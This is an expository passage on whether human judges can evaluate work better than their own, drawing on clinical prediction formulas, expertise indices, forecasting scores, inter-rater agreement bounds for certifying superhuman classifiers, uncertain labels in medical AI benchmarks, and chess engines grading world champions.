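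Most of these studies involved noisy or very complex situations, and the formulas were often wrong too, so the results do not show that experts overlook obvious signs. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas do better when cues are weak because statistical analysis can detect faint patterns that people miss, and because a formula, unlike a person, applies a pattern the same way every time. Formulas also do better in some highly predictable settings, such as running an airport train, where a person's attention would occasionally lapse.

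*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed how much this variability reduces accuracy. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to match the clinician's ratings as closely as possible. The fitting did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, but 25 of the 29 formulas predicted those diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated.

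A formula that copies a clinician's weighting of test scores can be more accurate than the clinician because it applies that weighting consistently. Goldberg measured accuracy as a correlation with the diagnosis. The best possible weighting of the 11 scores reached 0.46. The typical clinician's weighting had a correlation of 0.68 with that ideal, so a formula that applied it consistently reached 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The clinician was less consistent, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with their own formula, which reduced 0.31 to 0.24. Insights that the formula could not capture added about 0.05, so the clinician reached roughly 0.29 (0.28 before rounding), slightly below the formula.

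| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Simple formula from earlier research on diagnoses | 0.44 |

The gain from copying a clinician with a formula is small, and the diagnoses used as correct answers are a problem. They came from seven hospitals and clinics, and Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient groups as uncontaminated, presumably because whoever diagnosed the others might have seen the questionnaire. In the largest of those three groups, the typical clinician did better than the formula, 0.20 to 0.13. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a formula can match the expert it imitates than that it will usually do better.

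Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians helped more than replacing one of them with a formula, and fitting a formula to the average did not help further. Both methods remove random error but not errors the clinicians share. The same is true of an LLM judge fitted to experts' grades.

*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* presents evidence that formulas predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does, even when they weight every factor equally. This probably means that much of what an expert contributes is knowing which factors to look at.

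### Rating judges without an answer key

Since inconsistency does so much damage, measuring it might help identify good judges. In *Empirical assessment of expertise*, Weiss and Shanteau (2003) proposed the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index for fields that have no answer key. They reasoned that an expert must discriminate, by giving different ratings to different items, and be consistent, by giving similar ratings to similar items. Neither is enough alone, because a judge who gives every item five out of ten is perfectly consistent, and one who picks numbers at random gives many different ratings.

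The index divides the variance between a judge's ratings of different items by the variance between repeated ratings of the same item. Suppose three judges mark three essays out of ten, then mark them again a month later without remembering their first marks. Essay 1 is the weakest and essay 3 the best.

| Judge | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Variance between essays | Variance between repeats | Index |
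|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 8, 7 | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Ben | 3, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 9, 8 | 5, 6 | 3, 2 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

Ada's average marks for the three essays are 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, which are 2, 0 and 2 points from her overall average of 5.5. The squares of those distances add up to 8. This sum is multiplied by two, because she marked each essay twice, and divided by two, which is one less than the number of essays, so the variance between essays is 8. Her two marks for each essay differ by one point, so the variance between repeats is 0.5. Her index is 8 divided by 0.5, or 16. Ben puts the essays in roughly the right order, but his marks for different essays vary no more than his repeated marks for the same essay.

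Cleo marks essays by their length, and the weakest essay is the longest. She ranks the three essays in exactly the wrong order, but her index is more than twice Ada's. The index depends only on how the ratings vary, so it can't distinguish a judge who tracks quality from one who just as steadily tracks something irrelevant. Its inventors say a high score is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer whose reasoning is perfectly consistent but whose predictions are unrelated to reality.

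*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested the index on tasks with right answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted at a target. People's rankings on the index correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. Comparing each person with the group's average answer gave higher correlations, 0.70 and 0.89. Everyone in these experiments knew what they were trying to achieve and had some idea how, and consistent people are most likely to be right under those conditions.

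Results from realistic work are mixed. Weiss and colleagues report that in simulated air traffic control, controllers' scores on the index fell as the number of planes grew. With training, the scores kept rising after accident counts had stopped improving. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger of weather scenarios. In their first study, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. Goldberg also found that the clinicians whose ratings a formula could predict most closely were no more accurate than the rest. The index is useful for ruling out judges like Ben, but it can't identify judges like Cleo.

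### When the work is better than anything the judge learned from

Kahneman and Klein wrote about experts who judge more or less familiar situations. Their account suggests that both of their conditions could fail at once when experts judge work above the human range, but this is an inference that they did not test.

A senior lawyer may have read junior colleagues' memos for 20 years and often learned later which advice held up. Such a lawyer will have noticed that precisely worded, clearly structured memos tend to be right, because people who write that way have usually thought carefully. An AI system may write every memo that way, whether or not its reasoning is sound, and the lawyer then can't use wording and structure to tell good memos from better ones. Other cues could mislead the expert. An experienced engineer who sees a bridge design without a customary brace will suspect a beginner's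 mistake, and is usually right when the designer is human. A designer better than any human might leave out the brace because the bridge doesn't need it.

Outstanding AI work may have recognisable signs of its own, but the judge has had no chance to learn them, because all their feedback came from work by people. The nearest case in Kahneman and Klein is a crew of experienced firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding. They have never practised with a building in that state.

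Two of Kahneman and Klein's examples count against this inference. The chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find, but weaker players could recognise that the champions were right once someone led them through the idea. Similarly, few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. In both cases the judge can test the answer against things they already know, so the inference applies most strongly where judges go by signs of quality because they can't follow the work itself or don't have time to.

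A test would need a field with an independent check and performers who range from well below the judges to well above them. Judges would grade the work without knowing who or what had produced it. Researchers could fit a formula to each judge's grades, as Goldberg did, to find which features the judge rewards. They could then compare those features with the true results at each level of performance. If the inference is right, judges will still reward the same features in the strongest work, but those features will predict the results less well there. The levels would have to cover equally wide ranges of ability, because any correlation shrinks when the performers are nearly equal.

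The experiment could also separate the two conditions by giving half the judges prompt feedback on their grades for the strongest work. If their accuracy improved, they had lacked only practice. If it did not improve after long training, such work may contain no cues that people can perceive.

### Forecasting, where events do the scoring

Forecasts can be graded against what happened, without an expert judge. If one forecaster gives a 90% chance that a bill will pass by June and another gives 60%, the first scores better if the bill passes and worse if it fails. Grading requires knowing only the outcome, so it works equally well for a forecaster far better than any human.

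Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has used this method since 2024 to compare AI systems with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

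Knowing the outcomes also makes it possible to find the best performers. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals and far below the team of ten. Goldberg had pointed out that without known outcomes, there is no obvious way to pick the best judge from a group.

Comparisons between AI and human forecasters can still be unreliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. The company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical method for comparing the two grows less reliable over time, and planned a new human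 round for autumn 2026. Both sides can measure the accuracy of the AI forecasts without an expert's opinion, but they disagree about how well people would do on today's questions.

Tetlock's finding that experts had no advantage over newspaper readers concerned distant events, so it is compatible with the success of professional forecasters. Goldfarb and colleagues point to Tetlock's later work, in which forecasters who used structured methods and had their accuracy checked regularly did much better than unaided experts. When questions resolve within months, forecasters get the feedback they need to learn, and evaluators get a score soon enough to be useful. A forecast about 2050 provides neither, so anyone who wants to grade it now has to ask an expert, even though Tetlock's experts had no advantage on that kind of question.

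## What does agreement between experts show about accuracy?

Forecasts can be checked against later events, but most fields have no such check. Researchers there usually support their experts' answers by reporting how often the experts agree. Agreement is easy to measure and carries some information about accuracy. Under certain conditions, it can show that an AI system is more accurate than its human judges even when nobody knows the true answers. However, a system trained on those judges' answers may not meet the main condition.

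### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two doctors read the same 100 scans and say whether each shows a tumour. Both say yes on 20 scans and both say no on 60. They disagree on the other 20, with each doctor saying yes on ten of them. Their raw agreement is 80%.

Some of that agreement could be luck. Each doctor says yes on 30 scans. If they had handed out those answers at random, both would say yes 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both would say no 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of scans. Cohen's kappa, the most widely used correction for chance, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the doctors cover:

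kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. According to *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), kappa is easier to understand in terms of disagreement. These doctors disagree on 20% of scans, a little under half of the 42% expected by chance, so their kappa is about 0.52. That figure depends on how chance is defined. Cohen's kappa treats chance as each doctor tossing a coin weighted to their own rate of saying yes. If the coins were fair, the expected disagreement would be 50% and the doctors' kappa would be 0.60.

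Kappa also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the same doctors screen 100 healthier people. Both say yes on one scan and no on 85, and each alone says yes on 7 of the other 14. They now agree on 86% of scans, but kappa falls to 0.05, because two people who rarely say yes would agree on most scans by luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that Cohen's formula assumes judges guess on every case, which real judges don't do. If both doctors say no because they can see that the patients are healthy, the formula still counts much of that agreement as luck.

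Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heartbeats as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, but with so few recordings the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.67. One obstetrician calls 12 recordings abnormal, while the others call between six and nine abnormal. A researcher could raise kappa to 0.75 by leaving that obstetrician out, but the classifications don't show whether the obstetrician raises false alarms or notices trouble that the other four miss.

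Kappa is calculated without using the correct answers. In the first example, exactly one doctor is right on each of the 20 disputed scans. On each of the other 80, the doctors are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and kappa would still be 0.52.

### How shared errors raise agreement

Some of the agreement between trained doctors may come from shared errors. Suppose five judges are each right on 80% of a long list of yes/no items. How often they agree and how accurate their majority vote is both depend on whether they make errors on the same items.

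| How the errors fall | Agreement between any two judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge errs independently | 68% | 94% |
| All five are wrong together on 10% of items, and their other errors are independent | 82% | 89% |
| All five are wrong on the same 20% of items | 100% | 80% |

The judges are equally accurate in all three rows, but the panel that agrees most produces the worst ground truth, because voting removes only errors that the judges don't share.

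Higher agreement can still be a sign of higher accuracy. If a research team rewrites a confusing instruction and its judges then agree more often, they have probably become more accurate. But if a senior judge teaches the others to answer as the senior judge would, the panel may agree more often without becoming more accurate.

### An upper limit on the judges' accuracy

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that the agreement between two judges sets an upper limit on their accuracy. When an item has one true answer, two judges who are both right must give the same answer, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If each judge is right with probability p, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least p² of the time. Their agreement rate is therefore at least p², which means p is at most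 the square root of that rate. For example, if two such judges agree on 81% of items, each is at most 90% accurate.

For a larger panel, the method averages the agreement over all pairs of judges and takes the square root. The proof also pairs each judge with themselves, and these self-pairs always agree. Five judges make 25 ordered pairs, 5 of them self-pairs. If different judges agree 81% of the time, the average agreement is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.81) / 25 = 0.848, and the upper limit on the judges' average accuracy is about 0.92. Without the self-pairs, the limit is 0.90.

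Xu and colleagues use the lower figure in much of their analysis because it was closer to people's real accuracy in their tests and the two figures converge as the panel grows. But the lower figure is an approximation and can be too low when judges differ in skill. If one judge is always right and another is right 64% of the time, they agree on 64% of items. The square root of 0.64 is 0.80, but their average accuracy is 0.82.

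The assumption that judges' successes are not negatively related is usually plausible, because most people find the same items easy. It could fail if, for example, half the panel specialised in one disease and the other half in another. A cruder limit does not need this assumption. When two judges disagree, at most one is right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed their agreement plus half their disagreement. For the five judges this gives 81% + 9.5% = 90.5%, which is tighter than the limit of 0.92, so the upper limit is fairly safe.

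When experts share errors, the upper limit is still correct but less useful. The three doctors in the earlier example, who had all learned to dismiss the same faint shadow, agreed on every X-ray. Their upper limit is therefore 100%, so the method could never show that a system is better than they are, even if it read every X-ray correctly.

### A lower limit on the model's accuracy

To score an AI model, researchers combine the judges' answers into one label per item, usually by majority vote, and count how often the model gives the same answer. They normally call this figure the model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues show when this figure is a lower limit on the model's real accuracy.

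A model's accuracy and its agreement with the pooled label differ only on items where the pooled label is wrong. Among these items, accuracy counts those the model gets right, while agreement counts those on which it repeats the label's error. The model's accuracy is therefore at least as high as its agreement if, on these items, the model is right at least as often as it repeats the error.

Suppose this holds, and a model matches the five judges' pooled label on 94% of items. The model is then at least 94% accurate, while the average judge is at most 92% accurate. This shows that the model is more accurate than the average judge without using any true answers.

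The test relies on the condition about repeated errors. Suppose the pooled label is wrong on 60 of 1,000 yes/no items, and two models that pass the test each match the label on 94% of items, departing from it on 60. If the first model departs on exactly the 60 items where the judges were wrong, it is right on every item. If the second repeats all 60 errors and departs on 60 other items, it is wrong on 120 and only 88% accurate.

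The 88% model could easily be worse than the average judge. Suppose three of the five judges are wrong on each of the 60 items, one is wrong on each of another 385, and all five are right on the rest. Pairs of judges still agree 81% of the time on average, and the average judge is 88.7% accurate.

A gap between the limits can also arise by chance from the choice of test items. Xu and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which caps the probability that a sample average is far from the true one. If the limits are 0.94 and 0.92, their method gives no confidence that the model is really ahead with 1,000 test items, and about 91% confidence with 10,000.

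Even a valid certificate shows only that the model is better than the average judge. It doesn't show whether the model is better than the best judge or the pooled label. In the first row of the table above, a program that merely reproduced the majority vote would be 94% accurate and clearly better than each judge, without adding any information to the panel's votes.

### Tests on known answers and on language

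Xu and colleagues tested their theory on puzzles with known answers. Each of 100 computer-generated images contained 20 to 40 overlapping objects, and ten online workers picked the most common of three colours. In a second task with another 100 images, they picked the most common of five shapes. Workers were right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. On items that another worker had got right, their accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.0% and 58.6%. Their successes were therefore positively related, as the upper limit requires.

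The condition for the lower limit also held. For each task, the researchers trained a strong model on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128. On colours, both models were right every time the pooled human answer was wrong. On shapes, the strong model was right on 89.5% of the images that people got wrong, and the weak one on 57.9%. The method certified the strong model as better than the average worker when it used answers from more than four people for colours and more than six for shapes.

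These conditions favour the theory. The models learned to detect objects in generated images whose contents were known exactly, so they presumably had no human mistakes to learn from. The weak model's 57.9% is also not far above half, and with only 100 images, it is based on a few dozen human errors at most.

The researchers then turned to two established language benchmarks that had no independent check. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, three people rated the sentiment of each sentence from a film review, and researchers sorted the ratings into two or five classes. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, five people said whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

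| Benchmark | Upper limit for the average person | Same, without self-pairs | Best model's match with the pooled label | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Sentiment, five classes | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | not certified |
| Inference | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence figures use limits calculated without self-pairs, and these limits are not guaranteed to hold. The cruder limit, which needs no assumption, would be about 94.1% for two-class sentiment and 88.6% for inference, and both models would still score above it. The models date from 2020 and are now of historical interest. They were certified against ordinary annotators rather than specialists, and the certification is valid only if the condition about repeated errors holds. Xu and colleagues could not check that condition on these benchmarks,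 and they advise anyone using the method to collect some true answers to test it.

Such a check would have to include items on which the model and the judges agree, because any errors the model repeats from the judges would be among them. But if researchers had true answers for a random sample of items, they could also estimate the model's accuracy directly, without relying on limits. The method is most attractive when true answers are unavailable, but then nobody can test its main condition.

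### Do models repeat human errors?

A model trained on human labels tends to correct random errors but repeat the ones the labellers share. Suppose doctors label thousands of X-rays and sometimes click the wrong button. These slips follow no pattern in the images, so a model that learns what tumours generally look like will tend to correct them. Goldberg's formulas beat the clinicians they imitated for much the same reason. But a misconception that all the doctors share, like the one about the faint shadow, does follow a pattern, so the better the model learns from the data, the more reliably it will repeat the mistake.

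A model can therefore meet the condition for careless errors but not for misconceptions. Pooling judgements makes failure more likely, because the errors that remain after a majority vote are disproportionately those a model trained on similar labels will have learned.

People and models can also fail on the same items without learning from each other. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of image-recognition network to sort close-up photographs of skin growths into eight diagnoses. All five types got the same 823 photographs wrong. If every photograph had been equally difficult and the networks had erred independently, all five would have misclassified about three of the same photographs at most.

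Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed 190 of the photographs that the networks had got wrong and 80 that every network had got right, without being told the correct diagnoses. When a majority of the dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis, it was correct for 29.6% of the difficult photographs and 66.2% of the others. Most of the correct diagnoses that the researchers could trace to a source came from examining tissue under a microscope, so errors in the reference diagnoses probably don't explain the gap.

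Poor photographs partly explain this. The dermatologists struggled with 18 that were blurred or otherwise of low quality, and these were more common in the difficult group. They also agreed less on the difficult photographs, where a version of kappa for several judges fell from 0.46 to 0.28. Low agreement was a useful warning here, since the doctors were also less accurate on these photographs.

The study shows that human and machine errors tend to fall on the same images, but the lower limit's condition may still hold. With eight diagnoses to choose from, a network and a doctor can give different wrong answers for the same image, and that does not count as repeating an error. The dermatologists' majority was also wrong on about a third of the photographs that every network had got right. Photographs that every network gets right are presumably much more common than those that every network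 gets wrong, so the networks may be right on most of the images that doctors get wrong. But these networks learned largely from tissue diagnoses, and a network trained on dermatologists' opinions would have less chance to correct their errors.

### Scoring against uncertain labels

The theory so far assumes that every item has a true answer and that the judges' labels are attempts at it. In practice, developers often combine conflicting opinions into one label and then ignore the disagreement. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish two reasons to doubt such a label. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling process, for example from tired judges or a badly designed form, and more or better judges can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the item itself. Asking more dermatologists will not help if a photograph does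 not contain enough information to tell a mole from a melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues studied AI systems that choose among 419 skin conditions using three ordinary photographs per case. Several dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses for each case in order of likelihood. The usual method gives a condition one point each time a dermatologist ranks it first, half a point each time one ranks it second, and so on, and treats the condition with the most points as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead treated the lists as evidence. They used a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of diagnoses compatible with the lists, and scored each AI system against all of them.

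In one case, the six dermatologists' lists pointed to haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma as the two most likely diagnoses. One system included both in its top three, and another included haemangioma but not melanoma. If the official label is haemangioma, both systems count as fully correct. Under one version of the new method, the first system's list contained the most likely diagnosis from every generated set, while the second's did so for only 70% of the sets.

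The top diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. Measured accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which plausible set of answers the researchers used, and scoring against single labels typically overstated the systems' performance. When the researchers also tested whether the systems had found the second and third most likely conditions, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four systems changed. A developer who chose between the systems based on a two-point difference could therefore have chosen wrongly.

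The method measures only the doubt visible in the dermatologists' answers, so it misses errors they all share. The results also depend on how much Stutz and colleagues choose to trust the dermatologists. The researchers have no firm basis for choosing one level of trust, so they report a range of scores.

### Why experts and guessers can look alike

In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a coin-toss model to explain why uncertain labels hide differences in skill. Suppose five radiologists label an X-ray and the majority answer becomes the ground truth. If they split three to two, another radiologist with similar training has about a 60% chance of giving the majority answer. On a set of such X-rays, a competent radiologist has an expected score of 60%, and someone who flips a fair coin has an expected score of 50%. If nine in ten experts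 agree on every X-ray, the radiologist's expected score rises to 90% and the coin flipper's stays at 50%.

On 100 X-rays with a three-to-two split, a radiologist's chance of scoring at least 80% is about one in 60,000. A low score may therefore reflect the labels more than the expert's ability. Some scores are even lower when the condition is rare. Suppose the majority diagnoses a disease in ten of 1,000 patients, and a radiologist agrees with the majority on 90% of those ten and 90% of the other 990. The radiologist flags nine of the ten but also 99 of the 990, so only 8% of the flagged patients count as correct.

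Elangovan and colleagues checked the model on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings, including whether the X-ray showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. They compared three other radiologists with several AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced.

| How the five radiologists split | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
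|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Four to one | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The last row shows that the AI models were far behind radiologists, though the first row alone might suggest they were nearly as good. Disputed labels also made it harder to compare models with each other. Gemini 2.5 looked slightly better than Gemini 3 on the disputed labels, although Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

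An overall score can hide the effect. For enlarged hearts, radiologists scored 0.68 overall and Gemini 3 scored 0.66 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On the unanimous X-rays, radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. That gap is uncertain because only about six of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several expert answers per item and reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when even experts score poorly. In earlier work they cite, a poor performer could match the majority label as well as an expert did, or better, even on kappa-type measures.

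Their advice is good for exposing a system that is worse than the experts, but it is much less useful for identifying one that is better. Suppose a reader is always right, and the panel splits three to two on 100 X-rays, with the majority right on 60. The perfect reader matches the majority on those 60 and scores 60%, the same as an ordinary radiologist is expected to score. On the unanimous X-rays, ordinary radiologists already score 98% for support devices, so a better reader could score at most two points higher, and the perfect reader is marked wrong wherever all five labellers were wrong.

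## Can a weaker chess judge rank stronger players?

A perfect radiologist may look no better than an ordinary one when both are graded against the opinions of a divided panel. Chess has a better standard, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Researchers can have a judge grade the moves, then check whether the players with better grades win more. The best-known attempt used a computer program that was weaker than many of the world champions it graded.

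### Ratings from game results

Chess players normally get their ratings from results alone. According to Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, Arpad Elo developed the system in the United States in the 1950s, and the World Chess Federation adopted it from 1971. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other, with a draw counting as half a win. In the usual version of the formula:

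expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, and one rated 500 points above should score 95%. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a fixed factor. If the factor is 10 and a player rated 2600 beats one rated 2500, the winner gains 10 × (1 − 0.64) = 3.6 points. If the game were a draw, the higher-rated player would lose 1.4 points.

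Rating players by their results doesn't require anyone to understand the moves, so it can rate a program far stronger than any human. But ratings are a poor measure of how well someone played. CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017) points out that a player can win with poor moves if the opponent's are worse, and that ratings drift over time, which makes them unsuitable for comparing different eras.

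Results also provide little data. In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta point out that an average game of 40 moves gives one result but about 25 usable moves. Precision grows with the square root of the number of observations, so they reckon the moves are statistically five times better than the result. The drawback is that someone or something has to judge the moves.

### Scoring a player by their moves

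A chess program gives each possible move a value in pawns. A value of +1.00 means that the player would be about as well off as if they were a pawn ahead. To score a player, researchers take the value of the program's favourite move, subtract the value of the move actually played, and average this loss over many positions. Here are three invented positions:

| Position | Value of the program's best move | Value of the move played | Loss |
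|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.90 | 0.60 |

The player's average loss is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25 pawns per move, where lower is better. The player chose the program's top-rated move in position 1 and seems to have made a serious mistake in position 3.

Suppose the move in position 3 was a sacrifice that wins ten moves later, but the program searched only six moves ahead. The 0.60 is then the program's mistake, but it counts against the player, whose average should have been 0.05. Regan and colleagues therefore describe the method as measuring the difference between a player and a program, not the player's errors.

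### Crafty and the 14 champions

In 2006, Guid and Bratko's *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* used this method to compare 14 world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. The judge was Crafty, a free chess program rated about 2620. It examined over 37,000 positions from 1,397 world championship games, which took 36 computers more than ten days.

Crafty searched 12 plies ahead (six moves by each side), and 13 in endgames. The analysis began at move 12, mainly because players have often memorised the opening moves. It also left out a move if Crafty scored both that move and the move it ranked best at more than two pawns in either side's favour, since a player who is winning easily may sensibly choose a safe move over the best one.

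| Champion | Average loss per move | Average difficulty of positions | Estimated loss at average difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.28 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.32 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.31 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.32 | 0.130 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 0.38 | 0.137 |
| Tal | 0.149 | 0.40 | 0.146 |
| Euwe | 0.178 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.41 | 0.222 |

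José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first in Guid and Bratko's ranking of world chess champions, but he also had the simplest positions. Guid and Bratko measured a position's difficulty by running the chess program Crafty one ply deeper at a time. Whenever the move it rated best changed, they added the difference in value between the new best move and the second-best move to the difficulty score. When they estimated how each champion would have done in positions of average difficulty, Kramnik moved ahead of Capablanca.

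This correction probably misses some of the hardest positions. A position counts as difficult only if Crafty's top move changes within 12 plies. If Crafty would have to search deeper to find the right move, the position may look simple.

Guid and Bratko checked their measure against real results by comparing the two opponents' average losses per move in each game with the outcome. The correlation was 0.89, which shows that Crafty's evaluations tracked who was winning, but not that they identified the right moves as mistakes. The evaluation can only go from level to lost if the loser's moves give up more value than the winner's, so even a program that recognised a lost position very late would record larger losses for the loser at some point.

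### The objections to Crafty

Many readers objected that Crafty, a program rated 2620, could not grade players stronger than itself. The computer scientist Søren Riis made the most detailed case in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006). He noted that Crafty would give itself a perfect score. The stronger another program was, the more its moves would differ from Crafty's, so Crafty would tend to rank the best programs in reverse order. On this view, the study had only shown which champion played most like Crafty.

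Riis gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty marked down. It counted Bobby Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen as an error of 0.41 pawns, although the capture was the only clear way to win. It counted Garry Kasparov's crushing bishop move against Nigel Short as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among the 20 best moves. Riis also doubted that a stronger program would solve the problem. If both sides can force a draw, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against perfect play. Which of those moves is best in practice depends on what the opponent will find difficult.

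Guid and Bratko replied with a small model, which ChessBase published alongside Riis's review. Three players find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions. The judge finds it in only 70%. Each position also has ten inferior moves, and anyone who goes wrong picks one of them at random. The judge credits a player when both find the best move or both make the same mistake:

credited share = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − c) / n

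Here p is how often the player finds the best move, c is how often the judge does, and n is the number of inferior moves. The first player gets 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 10 = 63.3%. The others get 56.6% and 49.9%. All three figures are too low, but the order is right. The third player gains nothing from being exactly as strong as the judge.

In this model, the order is right whenever c is greater than 1/(n + 1), so the judge only has to do better than picking moves at random. With ten inferior moves, that threshold is about 9%. A judge who found the best move 20% of the time would credit the players with 18.8%, 17.6% and 16.4%. The gaps would shrink from ten percentage points to 1.2, so this judge would need far more positions to tell the players apart.

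The model assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the players'. Riis's examples challenge that assumption, because they suggest that Crafty makes mistakes where great attacking players are at their best. Such mistakes could put the champions in the wrong order.

One result in the 2006 study counts against Riis's strongest claim. Guid and Bratko also used Crafty to score five strong programs' play in matches against top human players. The programs' average losses ranged from 0.062 to 0.090, lower than any champion's overall figure, so Crafty did not penalize them for being strong. However, the programs may have scored well partly because they chose moves in much the same way as Crafty. Each program also played only four to eight of these games, too few to show whether Crafty could rank the programs against each other.

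### Weaker and stronger programs as judges

A direct way to test the objection is to change the judge's strength and see whether the ranking changes. Guid, Pérez and Bratko (2007) did this in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?*, comparing Crafty's verdicts at every search depth from 2 to 12 plies. Ken Thompson found in 1982 that searching one ply deeper could add over 200 rating points. The gain shrinks at greater depths, but Crafty was far weaker at 2 plies than at 12.

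Crafty's evaluation of a single position could change a great deal with search depth, but its ranking of the champions changed much less. In one position from the 1961 title match, Crafty put Mikhail Tal 1.46 pawns behind at 2 plies but only 0.07 behind at 12, and it did not choose the move Tal played until 12 plies. Yet even when Crafty searched only two or three plies, Capablanca and Kramnik ranked clearly ahead of the other champions, and Max Euwe and Steinitz clearly behind them.

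The researchers also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions from each champion's games. Guid and Bratko report in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. His lead therefore did not depend on a few lucky positions. But the samples overlapped and could not show how he would have done in new games. For example, Fischer's only title match, against Boris Spassky in 1972, supplied about 600 positions, so each sample of his moves contained most of them. Guid, Pérez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger program, a deeper search or more positions would be unlikely to change the order of players whose scores differed significantly.

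In 2011, Guid and Bratko tested this with three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. They compared the play of Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz with a control group of more than 20,000 positions from the other champions' games. Every program ranked Capablanca first at every search depth, followed by the control group, then Euwe, then Steinitz.

Rybka 3 then scored all 14 champions. Its scores preserved the clear differences between players but not the close ones. Crafty had put Anatoly Karpov ahead of Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3 put Kasparov ahead at almost every depth. Fischer also did considerably better under Rybka 3. The scores varied widely between programs, so a loss of 0.13 pawns means little unless compared with other scores from the same program.

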